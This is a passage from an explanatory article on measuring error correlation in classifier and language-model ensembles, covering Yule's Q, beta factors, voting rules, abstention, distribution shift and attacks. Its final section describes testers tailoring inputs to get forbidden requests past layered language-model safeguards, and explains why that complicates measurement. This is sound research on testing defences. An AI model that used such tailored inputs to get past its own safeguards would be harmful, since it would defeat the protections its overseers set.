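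No safety standard or published safety case appears to set a threshold for *Q*, though many safety cases are never published. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), identical to the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, comes closest to the subject. It recommends combining redundancy with diversity, for example by using different teams, training data, labelling rules or sensors. It also raises the question of whether diversity metrics are suitable for choosing an ensemble's members, but gives no number.

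### Which values guarantee a benefit?

Kuncheva and colleagues looked for values of *Q* low enough to guarantee that a vote beats independent voters. They repeated their enumeration for three equally accurate classifiers with 10, 20 or 30 objects and accuracies from 0.6 to 0.9. For each accuracy, they then found how low the average *Q* must be before every remaining arrangement is better than independence:

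| Accuracy of each member | 10 objects | 20 objects | 30 objects | Very many objects (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.43 | −0.36 |
| 0.7 | −0.63 | −0.45 | −0.52 | −0.37 |
| 0.8 | −1 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.41 |
| 0.9 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.46 |

By the published figures, a majority vote is guaranteed to beat independent classifiers only if the average *Q* is below about −0.4 at an accuracy of 0.6, or reaches −1 at an accuracy of 0.9. The second requirement is so strict because there are only 30 objects. Three independent classifiers with an accuracy of 0.9 reach 97.2%, but a single wrong majority decision among 30 objects lowers the accuracy to 96.7%. The vote must therefore be right on every object to beat independence, which is guaranteed only when *Q* is −1, meaning that no two members ever share a mistake.

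The published values also seem to be stricter than intended. A recalculation reproduces them only if the vote has to beat a vote of five independent classifiers instead of three. When each classifier is 70% accurate, that means beating 83.7% instead of 78.4%. The last column of the table gives the limits for beating three, assuming an unlimited number of objects. At an accuracy of 0.9, the worst case is one pair that is wrong together on 2.8% of inputs, with a *Q* of 0.63, while the other two pairs share no mistakes and have a *Q* of −1. The average *Q* is −0.46, but the vote is no more accurate than that of three independent classifiers.

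Even the corrected limits are of little practical use, because the language models in the studies described so far had positively correlated errors, so none of their ensembles would meet them.

We can more easily guarantee that a vote beats a single member. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) noted that each of their ten measures has a threshold beyond which this improvement is certain, at least for three classifiers with an accuracy of 0.6. For three members with the same error rate *q* and the same table for every pair, we can calculate the threshold for *Q* at any accuracy. The vote fails on at most 3*D* of inputs, so it is certain to beat a single member if *D* is less than *q*/3.

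At exactly that value, both members of a pair are wrong on *q*/3 of inputs, each is wrong alone on 2*q*/3, and both are right on the remaining 1 − 5*q*/3. Putting these shares into the formula for *Q* and simplifying gives

$$Q_{\text{limit}} = \frac{3-9q}{3-q}$$

| Error rate of each member | Improvement is certain if *Q* is below | Same limit as an error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.23 | −0.11 |
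| 33.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| 1% | 0.97 | 0.33 |

The limit depends so strongly on accuracy that no single cut-off on *Q* suits all ensembles. If three models are each wrong 1% of the time, a *Q* of 0.5 means the vote fails on at most 0.09% of inputs, so voting cuts the error rate at least elevenfold. If each is wrong 40% of the time, the same *Q* allows a failure rate anywhere from 22% to 58%. A cut-off of −0.23 would be safe for the less accurate models but would reject many accurate ensembles that are certain to benefit from voting.

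The limits are also one-sided. A *Q* above the limit does not show that voting does harm, because the failure rate could still be as low as *D*.

For three members with different error rates, the rule for *D* is simpler and more general than any rule for *Q*. If the double-fault rates of the three pairs add up to less than the error rate of the best member, the vote beats that member. This holds on the test set, but *Q* and *D* are both estimates, and they can be very uncertain when the models are accurate.

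### How precisely can a test measure Q?

When the four counts are large enough, the standard error of *Q*, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(Q) = \frac{1-Q^2}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_{11}}+\frac{1}{N_{10}}+\frac{1}{N_{01}}+\frac{1}{N_{00}}}$$

The square root is the standard error of the log odds ratio, and the factor in front converts it to the scale of *Q*. Since the formula adds the reciprocals of the counts, the smallest count contributes most to the standard error. For accurate models, that is usually the number of shared mistakes.

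A and B share ten mistakes in 10,000 tests. A trial of 1,000 tests with one shared mistake and nine separate mistakes for each classifier would also give a *Q* of 0.85, but its standard error would be about 0.16 instead of 0.05. The approximate 95% confidence interval, calculated on the log odds ratio scale, would run from 0.16 to 0.98 instead of from 0.72 to 0.92.

The small trial is compatible with nearly independent classifiers and with near-duplicates. Even if their errors were completely independent, two classifiers with ten mistakes each in 1,000 tests would share at least one of them about 10% of the time. (With a count of one, the formula itself is only a rough guide.)

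So a cut-off must allow for chance variation in the measured *Q*. Suppose an engineer requires 95% confidence that *Q* is below 0.9. If the measured *Q* is 0.85 and the proportions are the same as for A and B, the test needs about 16,000 inputs. Averaging *Q* over many pairs reduces the uncertainty less than it would if the pairs were independent, because they share members and all use the same inputs.

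Small samples are also a problem when selecting ensembles from a pool. Wu and colleagues mention that the scores could be calculated from 100 sampled mistakes. If those 100 inputs were spread evenly over the four cells, *Q* would be 0 with a standard error of 0.2. With 1,013 ensembles to choose from, some will look diverse by chance.

### Starting from a tolerable failure rate

Engineers can avoid these problems by setting a maximum acceptable failure rate for the vote and then testing the vote itself. They need labelled inputs that were not used to train or choose the members and that resemble the inputs the system will receive.

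Suppose the vote never fails in *n* independent tests. If its true failure rate were *p*, the probability of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n*. An engineer who can tolerate one failure in 1,000 inputs therefore needs 3,000 tests without a failure. A few failures do not rule out a system, but they increase the number of tests required:

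| Vote failures in *n* tests | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% upper limit on the failure rate | 3.0/*n* | 4.7/*n* | 6.3/*n* | 10.5/*n* | 17.0/*n* |

These limits hold however the members' errors are correlated, provided the tests are independent of each other. Successive frames from one camera are not independent. ISO/IEC TR 5469 also describes putting a confidence limit on the error rate, and warns that this relies on the test data being similar enough to the data encountered in use.

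Choosing the best of several ensembles on the same test set used to calculate the limit makes the limit too low. If an engineer tests 20 ensembles and wants 95% confidence that all 20 limits hold, the limit for an ensemble with no failures rises from 3/*n* to about 6/*n*. Testing the chosen ensemble on fresh data avoids this increase.

The main drawback of direct testing is the amount of data it needs when failures are very rare. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help …?*, estimated how much data it would take to show that a car's perception software causes fewer deaths than human drivers. Under their most favourable assumptions, a direct test would need 1.5 trillion labelled frames.

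They then considered two neural networks that can each detect another road user alone, so the system fails only if both fail. If their errors are independent, each network can be tested separately against a much looser target, and about 52 million frames are enough. With an error correlation of only 0.01, the requirement rises to about 37 billion frames.

Gottschalk and colleagues show that measuring a low error correlation takes nearly as many inputs as testing the networks together, so a low measured correlation cannot justify the smaller test. If two networks each fail once in 1,000 inputs and the target is one joint failure in a million, testing the pair directly takes about three million inputs without a joint failure. Relying on the networks' separate failure rates instead would require showing that their error correlation is no more than about 0.001. The standard error of a correlation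 near zero is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so this takes some 2.7 million inputs.

In their own experiments, the correlations were far too high anyway. Pairs of small networks trained on the same images of handwritten letters had an error correlation of 0.71. Training on separate images lowered it to 0.58, and average accuracy fell from 91.2% to about 89.7%. On CIFAR-10, correlations were 0.65 or higher in every configuration. Gottschalk and colleagues used simple networks and academic datasets and call the results preliminary, but even 0.58 is far above 0.01.

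### The beta factor in hardware safety

Engineers who build redundant hardware have a standard way of allowing for joint failures, called the beta-factor method. The *beta factor*, *β*, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with the other components. If a component fails at rate *λ*, the method assigns *βλ* to common causes and (1 − *β*)*λ* to independent failures.

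IEC 61508 is a general standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems. Annex D of Part 6 provides a method for hardware-related common-cause failures only (IEC, 2010), and the draft of the next edition also applies beta factors to hardware (IEC, 2025). Neither sets a limit on how often two trained models may make the same mistake.

According to *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, by the consultancy exida, the standard lists values of *β* of 0.5–5% for programmable electronics and 1–10% for field equipment. *β* would be about 9% for A and B, near the top of the range for field equipment, and above 50% for Gottschalk and colleagues' networks. An engineer who applied a typical hardware value to such networks would badly underestimate how often they fail together.

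Even for hardware, assumed values can be too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They recommended beta factors of 11–20% for seven equipment groups, compared with 5–7% in the handbook the industry had been using. The largest change was for fire dampers, from 5% to 20%. Some installations had no common-cause failures in an equipment group where others had many.

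A beta factor is more useful than *Q* for estimating risk, because multiplying it by a failure rate gives a rate of joint failure. But it cannot fully describe a vote either, because the basic method assumes that a common cause disables every component at once, as the covered lens did. In that case, common causes make a vote of three fail at a rate of *D*, the lower end of the range from *D* to 3*D*. SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* describes a method that corrects for this by multiplying the common-cause rate by a factor for each voting arrangement, such as two out of three.

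### A worked decision

Suppose a car has three classifiers that vote on whether there is an obstacle, and its engineers will accept vote failures on at most 0.5% of frames. They test the vote on 20,000 labelled frames, spaced far enough apart to be nearly independent. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

Each classifier is wrong on 230 frames, or 1.15%. All three are wrong on 30 frames, exactly two on 100, and exactly one on 400. The vote is therefore wrong on 130 frames, or 0.65%, which is too high. Adding two classifiers could correct the vote on some of the 100 frames where two are wrong, but it could also introduce errors on some of the 400 where only one is wrong.

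The engineers have two candidate pairs of classifiers. Each classifier in the accurate pair is wrong on about 1.5% of frames, often the same frames the existing three get wrong. Each classifier in the weak pair is wrong on 30% of frames, but its errors are independent of the other's and of everything else.

| | Current three | With the accurate pair | With the weak pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average *Q* | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.29 |
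| Close losses corrected | – | 62 | 49 |
| Close wins spoiled | – | 14 | 36 |
| Vote failures in 20,000 frames | 130 | 82 | 117 |
| Failure rate | 0.65% | 0.41% | 0.59% |
| 95% upper limit | 0.75% | 0.49% | 0.68% |

Requiring an average *Q* below 0.9, or choosing the lowest *Q*, would accept the weak pair and reject the accurate one. Yet the accurate pair prevents 48 failures and the weak pair only 13. The accurate pair's advantage over the current ensemble is also too large to be chance, since it corrects 62 wrong votes and makes 14 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 48 frames (95% confidence interval about 31 to 65).

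For weighted votes between language models, Ali similarly recommends measuring the effect of pooling directly where the votes exist, and using a predictive formula only to screen candidates beforehand.

The accurate pair's upper limit of 0.49% is just within the target, but the engineers used the same frames to compare two pairs. To be 95% confident that the limits for both pairs hold, they must calculate each at 97.5% confidence. This raises the accurate pair's limit to 0.51%, just above the target.

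They should therefore choose the accurate pair provisionally and test the five-member ensemble on new frames. With 20,000 frames, the ensemble passes if its vote fails at most 83 times. If its true failure rate is 0.41%, its chance of passing is only a little better than even. With 40,000 frames, up to 176 failures are allowed, and the chance of passing at the same true failure rate rises to about five in six. The larger test is therefore probably worth the extra labelling.

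## What changes under other voting rules, new conditions and attack?

The engineers who chose between two pairs of classifiers had already decided to use a majority vote, and they tested it on frames like those the car would meet. The same extra classifiers could help more under another voting rule, or less. The test results may no longer apply if the inputs change or if someone chooses inputs to make the system fail.

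### When one member can stop the car

Majority voting is one of the *k-of-n* rules, which accept a case if at least *k* of the *n* members approve it. A car that drives on only when all three classifiers output "clear" follows a 3-of-3 rule, if "clear" counts as approval. Each classifier has a veto, because its alarm alone makes the car brake.

A classifier that joins such an ensemble can add an alarm but can't cancel one. The added alarm can turn a miss into a detection if the frame contains an obstacle, or a correct decision into a false alarm if the frame is clear. Adding a classifier therefore never increases the number of missed obstacles or reduces the number of false alarms, however accurate it is and however strongly its errors are correlated with the others'.

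The earlier example with 100 hard-to-see obstacles and 900 clear frames shows the size of the trade. Each classifier detects an obstacle 40% of the time and raises a false alarm on 5% of clear frames, with independent errors within each group:

| Classifiers, each with a veto | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed obstacles | 60 | 36 | 22 | 8 |
| False alarms | 45 | 88 | 128 | 204 |

Using five classifiers instead of one doubles the total number of mistakes but prevents most of the missed obstacles. With three classifiers, a majority vote misses about 65 obstacles and raises six or seven false alarms. The veto rule is better if a missed obstacle does at least three times as much harm as a false alarm.

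Computer security has the same tradeoff. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) discusses systems that combine several intrusion detectors and report a threat if any one of them does. Adding a detector can raise the share of intrusions detected and cannot lower it, but it also brings more false alarms and higher running costs.

A panel can also use a rule between a majority vote and a single veto. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 language models check whether other models' outputs were valid. The majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid outputs, because the models tended to approve. When four votes were enough to reject an output, the panel caught 30.9% of the invalid outputs and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. The stricter rule made up for only a little of the models' shared leniency.

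The wording of such a rule matters when some members fail to answer. "Reject if four members reject" and "accept if eleven members approve" are equivalent when all 14 members vote. If ten approve and four return nothing, the output is accepted under the first wording but rejected under the second. In *Beyond Consensus*, a rule that treated missing votes as rejections did slightly worse than the veto.

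### Why one error correlation is not enough

Under a veto rule, the car misses an obstacle only if every classifier misses it, so overlapping misses are harmful. Overlapping false alarms are useful because they reduce needless braking. Three classifiers that each raise 45 false alarms make the car brake needlessly 45 times if the alarms fall on the same frames and 135 times if they all fall on different ones. The ideal classifiers would miss different obstacles but raise false alarms on the same frames. A single error correlation over all frames mixes overlapping misses with overlapping false alarms.

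Pooling the frames can create a correlation that exists in neither group, as it did with easy and hard frames. In the example above, the classifiers' errors are independent within both the obstacle frames and the clear frames. But each classifier is wrong on 60% of the obstacle frames and only 5% of the clear ones, so over all 1,000 frames the error correlation is 0.29 and *Q* is 0.75.

Language models that review code in panels also make the two kinds of mistake at very different rates. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), panels wrongly rejected 7.5% of correct programs when the vote was not close and 33.7% when it was. They wrongly accepted 39.1% of faulty programs when the vote was not close and 53.6% when it was. About 80% of the programs were correct, so a lenient reviewer could score well on overall accuracy while accepting a lot of faulty code.

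The largest test of separate correlations is in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, a July 2026 study by Haifeng Li and Mo Hai. They had 28 language models approve or reject 1,557 items, each with a known right answer. The items were factual claims with evidence, worked mathematics solutions, short programs, and answers to questions that invite misconceptions. Each model voted four times on each item, giving 174,384 votes.

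Li and Hai used the same hidden scores as tetrachoric correlation, but estimated the correlations between those scores separately for good and bad items. They used the odd-numbered items to estimate these correlations and how often each model approves good and bad items. They then predicted the loss of every *k*-of-*n* rule on the even-numbered items, for committees of three to nine members. The loss is the share of good items rejected plus a weight times the share of bad items accepted. The weight, which ranged from 0.25 to 4, reflects how common bad items are and how much harm accepting one does.

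| Assumption about the members' errors | *R*² | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.840 | 0.193 |
| Same correlation for every pair | 0.906 | 0.148 |
| Each pair has its own correlation | 0.967 | 0.088 |

An *R*² of 1 would mean perfect predictions. Allowing for correlation clearly improved the predictions, but it is harder to tell how much separating good items from bad ones helped. The last two rows of the table both separate them, and Li and Hai report no version that pools them. The average latent correlation between open models from different families was also nearly the same for good items (0.58) as for bad ones (0.60), although individual pairs could differ.

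Better predictions improved decisions only slightly. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the best threshold under the assumption of independence lowered the loss to 52.50, and adding the correlations lowered it to 50.77. More than four fifths of the improvement therefore came from taking into account the losses from the two kinds of mistake, which requires no measure of diversity.

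Li and Hai also prove that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than near-unanimous approval if errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases. Suppose nine classifiers check a road for obstacles, and on 5% of frames a covered lens makes all of them output "clear". On the other frames, each outputs "clear" independently, with probability 0.9 if the road is clear and 0.1 if there is an obstacle. Nine "clear" votes are only about eight times as likely on a clear road as on a blocked one, because the lens may be covered. Eight "clear" votes and one alarm are nearly five million times as likely on a clear road, because the alarm shows that the lens is not covered. A veto rule, which brakes on any alarm, would brake in the second case but not in the first, even though the second is much stronger evidence that the road is clear.

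### One vote for each model family

If several members are near-copies, they can win a majority vote on their own. Suppose an ensemble contains three copies of one classifier and two other classifiers whose errors are independent, and each is 90% accurate. The copies decide every vote, so the ensemble is also 90% accurate. Giving the three copies a single vote between them raises accuracy to 97.2%, because the ensemble now has three independent votes. But if the other two classifiers are only 60% accurate, the same change lowers accuracy from 90% to 79.2%, because two weak members can now outvote a strong one.

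Bugaud found both effects in the March 2026 study of 17 models that answer questions about images. Five of the 17 came from one family, Qwen2.5-VL. In the family-level method, the models in each family vote first, and the eight family answers then go to a second vote. Both rounds give more weight to more accurate voters. Another method uses a single round but reduces the weight of models from large families, so that five equal models from one family together count as about 2.6 votes. It also gives more weight to families with a strong member.

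| Score, % | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 86.29 | 82.88 | 64.25 |
| One vote per model, weighted by accuracy | 86.70 | 85.87 | 64.02 |
| One vote per family | 86.57 | 85.27 | 64.18 |
| Reduced weight for large families | 86.87 | 86.07 | 64.33 |

Family voting scored between 18% and 26% on questions where the best model was right but the ordinary vote was wrong. The ordinary vote scores zero on these questions by definition, so no other rule could do worse. These questions make up 2.5% of VQAv2, and family voting gained about 0.65 points from them. It lost about 0.7 points on a much larger group of questions that the best model and the ordinary vote had both got right, because weaker families now had more influence.

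Family voting did the most harm on TextVQA, which requires models to read text in images. The Qwen2.5-VL family included the models that read text best, while a model that was the only member of its family scored 46.4%. Family voting also discards information about how strongly a family's members agree, since a family split three to two casts the same vote as a unanimous one. On TextVQA, an ensemble of only the best model from each family scored 0.74 points lower than the full ensemble of 17, so the other members' votes were not redundant.

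These results favour a partial correction, but it gains only 0.17 to 0.31 points over the ordinary weighted vote. Family is also a rough guide to which models fail together. The average error correlation on VQAv2 was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them, so even one vote per family leaves most of the correlation. After Li and Hai adjusted for the models' ability and the type of task, their data no longer showed a clear link between sharing a family and making correlated errors on bad items.

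### Declining to answer

An ensemble can *abstain* when its members disagree or have low confidence, and pass the decision to a person or a safer fallback, such as slowing the car down. Abstaining can make wrong answers much rarer, but only if the person or fallback handles those inputs well.

A small 2024 experiment from Barcelona illustrates the trade-off. In *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, Aldomà, Brando and colleagues trained small neural networks to recognize 43 types of German road sign and arranged three of them in a cascade. A separate network estimates how likely the first model is to be right about an image. If the estimate is above 0.9, the first model answers. Otherwise the image goes to the second model and, if that fails the same check, to the third. If all three fail, the cascade declines to answer.

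| Share of 12,630 test images | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, always answering | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| First model, declining when unsure | 52.7% | 5.5% | 41.7% |
| Full cascade | 64.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% |
| Full cascade, always answering | 67.3% | 32.7% | 0% |

Most of the drop from 37.5% to 7.9% wrong answers came from declining to answer rather than from adding models. The first model alone, when allowed to decline, was wrong on only 5.5% of images. The other two models answered another 1,739 images, 1,436 correctly and 303 incorrectly. Adding them is therefore worthwhile if declining an image is more than about 17% as bad as giving a wrong answer (303 divided by 1,739). Otherwise, it is better to use the first model alone.

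In a voting ensemble, the simplest way to abstain is to answer only when all members agree. With two possible answers, the ensemble is then wrong only when every member is wrong, so its rate of wrong answers is the all-wrong rate *F*. The low-sun and covered-lens ensembles show how differently this can turn out:

| | Majority vote: wrong | Unanimity rule: wrong | Unanimity rule: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
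| Low sun, 3 members | 6.4% | 1.7% | 20% |
| Low sun, 5 members | 6.0% | 0.5% | 30% |
| Covered lens, 3 members | 1.7% | 1.0% | 14% |
| Covered lens, 5 members | 1.1% | 1.0% | 22% |

Requiring unanimity helps the low-sun ensemble a great deal, because its members usually disagree on hard frames. Unanimity can't prevent failures caused by a covered lens, and adding two members only makes that ensemble decline more often.

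With more than two possible answers, wrong members can also give themselves away by choosing different wrong answers. Ning Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, derives how often all *n* members agree on one wrong answer:

$$P(\text{all agree on one wrong answer}) = s^n F$$

Here *s* is the probability that a wrong member picks the most common wrong answer. If *s* is one half, four wrong members all pick that answer only one time in 16. The formula assumes that no other wrong answer gets several votes, and that members choose independently once they are wrong.

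Liu tested four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5). All four gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of problems from MATH-500, 3.0% of GPQA science questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions. A version of the formula that allows for several tempting answers predicted 0.6%, 3.0% and 15.5%. Unanimity is therefore good evidence that an answer is correct on mathematics problems, where wrong answers tend to differ, but much weaker evidence on MMLU-Pro.

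Liu attributes the MMLU-Pro figure to the ten answer options, but having more options should make wrong answers less likely to coincide by chance. The panel was also right on only 45.8% of these questions, while the best model in Kim's audit reached 85%, so the way Liu ran the test may explain some of the shared errors.

Other studies also show how many questions an ensemble has to decline to be more accurate on the rest. The nine judges that Kohli tested were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs. They were right on 90.9% of those, compared with 72.0% for the majority vote on all pairs. If they answered only when unanimous, they would decline about two thirds of the pairs and still get one in eleven of the rest wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used a second model to flag answers that the first might have got wrong. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge,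 accuracy came close to 100% when the system answered only the 20% of questions with the least disagreement.

Choosing diverse members helps less under a strict rule than under a majority vote. The five-model ensembles that Tieman and Markou selected for diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers when three members had to agree. When four had to agree, these ensembles answered fewer questions than others of similar accuracy, and their answers were right equally often. Disagreement between members, which had prevented some wrong majorities under the three-vote rule, mostly caused the ensembles to abstain under the four-vote rule.

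### Does measured diversity survive new conditions?

All these figures come from test inputs, and the inputs in use may be different. The simplest change is in the mix of conditions. Suppose the low-sun classifiers stay exactly the same, but winter makes low sun more common:

| Share of frames with low sun | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each classifier wrong | 10% | 30% | 55% |
| Error correlation | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
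| *Q* | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Vote of three wrong | 6.4% | 29.1% | 57.5% |

*Q* improves steadily while the vote gets worse, so an operator who monitored only *Q* would see a system becoming more diverse. When every frame has low sun, the errors are independent because all frames are equally hard, but the vote fails more often than a single classifier.

Engineers can prepare for this kind of change by measuring failures separately for each condition and recalculating the total for a new mix. They can't do that for conditions missing from the test. The ensemble's failures under those conditions depend on whether its members react to the new inputs in the same way. Tieman and Markou describe differences in how members react as *response diversity*, a term from ecology, where species that do the same job in an ecosystem protect it only if they respond differently to a disturbance.

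Few published studies seem to measure the same ensemble's error correlation before and after such a change. Most experiments track accuracy or disagreement, which give only indirect evidence of how the correlation changed.

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) compared image classifiers on familiar test pictures and on similar pictures from other sources. The ensembles' diversity changed between the two, which the paper attributes to a rise in the single models' average uncertainty on unfamiliar pictures. Greater diversity on unfamiliar pictures may therefore mean only that every member has become less sure, and doesn't show that members have started to correct each other's mistakes.

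Disagreement can also rise too little to show how often the models are wrong. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) tested groups of ten networks on a shifted version of a picture-recognition task, where each network was wrong about 68% of the time. Networks trained on different data disagreed on 70% of pictures, while those that differed only in their random starting values disagreed on 59%. Pairs in the second group therefore agreed on about 41% of pictures, but each network was right on only about 32%, so two networks must have given the same wrong answer on at least 9% of pictures, on average.

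Training members to disagree doesn't prevent correlated errors on new data if they learn to disagree only on data like the training data. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (2019) found that ensembles trained this way often performed poorly when the test data differed even mildly from the training data. It proposes instead rewarding members for extrapolating differently beyond the training data. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) found that even on images with heavy added noise, the best ensembles were those with the best individual members, whose predictions differed relatively little.

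A shift in conditions can also turn an error made by a minority of the models into one made by most of them. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) asked eight language models to find one item hidden in a long sequence of irrelevant text. It set each model's weight in the ensemble using 500 sequences with the item at the end, then tested the models on 500 with the item in the middle, where many models are less attentive. Standard ways of combining the answers failed because most of the models shared a weakness that the first set had not revealed. The experiment shows that this can happen but not how often, since one model was deliberately included for being prone to the problem.

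*Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) points out that noise or blur can distort the confidence estimates that determine whether a small model answers or passes an input on. This adds a risk for systems that abstain, because in a cascade like the one for road signs, an unfamiliar image might get past the 0.9 check when the system should have declined it.

Tieman and Markou found that models that write chat answers differently share somewhat fewer mistakes on exams, which is the best evidence that some diversity does carry over between settings. The association was clearly different from zero on only four of the ten benchmarks. It was strongest on two of the hardest tests, with a rank correlation of −0.45 on Humanity's Last Exam and −0.34 on GPQA. Knowing which pairs of models are more alike in one setting gives some idea of which will be more alike in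 another, but it doesn't predict how often the vote will fail there.

### When someone chooses the inputs

An attacker doesn't draw inputs at random from a test set. For two intrusion detectors A and B, let $m_A(x)$ and $m_B(x)$ be the probabilities that they miss intrusion *x*. If the detectors err independently on any given intrusion, Littlewood and Strigini write the probability that both miss the next one as

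$$P(\text{both miss}) = \sum_x P(x)\,m_A(x)\,m_B(x)$$

This is the Littlewood–Miller result for redundant software, written as a sum over inputs. During an attack, the attacker determines *P*(*x*), the share of each kind of input, which otherwise depends on circumstances. *Q*, error correlation and *D* are all averages over *P*(*x*), so the attacker can change them without changing either detector.

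An invented example with three kinds of intrusion shows how large the effect can be:

| Kind of intrusion | Share of test cases | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 1% | 40% | 0.4% |
| Second | 49% | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Third | 2% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| All | 100% | 21% | 21% | 0.9% |

An attacker who uses only the third kind of intrusion gets past both detectors 25% of the time. That kind made up only 2% of the test, so it hardly affected the average. Across the whole test, the two detectors look like an excellent pair, with a *Q* of −0.77 and only a fifth as many shared misses as independent detectors with the same average miss rates.

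Littlewood and Strigini note that once intruders find a security hole, they may exploit it intensively until someone closes it. An input that causes a joint failure can then become the most common input, even if it makes up only one in a million ordinary inputs. If the members share a weakness, defeating all of them may take little more effort than defeating one.

They still consider probabilities useful, because the defender is uncertain about what attackers will do even if the attackers are not. They advise measuring each detector separately against each kind of attack and choosing detectors with complementary weaknesses. For each kind, the probability that both detectors miss an attack can't exceed the lower of their two miss rates, whether or not their errors are independent. In the example, the limits are 1%, 1% and 50%, which makes the third kind stand out. The method can't cover kinds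 of attack that nobody has thought of.

Testing against an adversary raises a further statistical problem, which *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes for safeguards around language models. All pairwise measures in this field compare two members' records on the same inputs. If testers tailor inputs to each safeguard separately, the two records cover different inputs, and the measure no longer means the same thing.

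Suppose testers have ten forbidden requests and prepare two inputs for each, one to get past safeguard A and one to get past safeguard B. Every input gets past the safeguard it was prepared for but is stopped by the other. The double-fault rate is then 100% if testers count by request, because both safeguards fail on every request, but zero if they count by input, because no input gets past both. Neither figure predicts how the two safeguards together would do against inputs chosen to get past both, so testers have to measure that on the assembled system.

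Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that zero is the wrong baseline for correlations between records counted by request. Two separate runs of the same test on a model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, and none of the 21 pairs of safeguards was clearly above that level. Some requests are easier to get past a model than others, and this makes any two records correlated, just as uneven difficulty makes ordinary errors correlated. Confidence limits from ordinary testing don't carry over to attacks, because they assume that future inputs will come from the same source as the test inputs.
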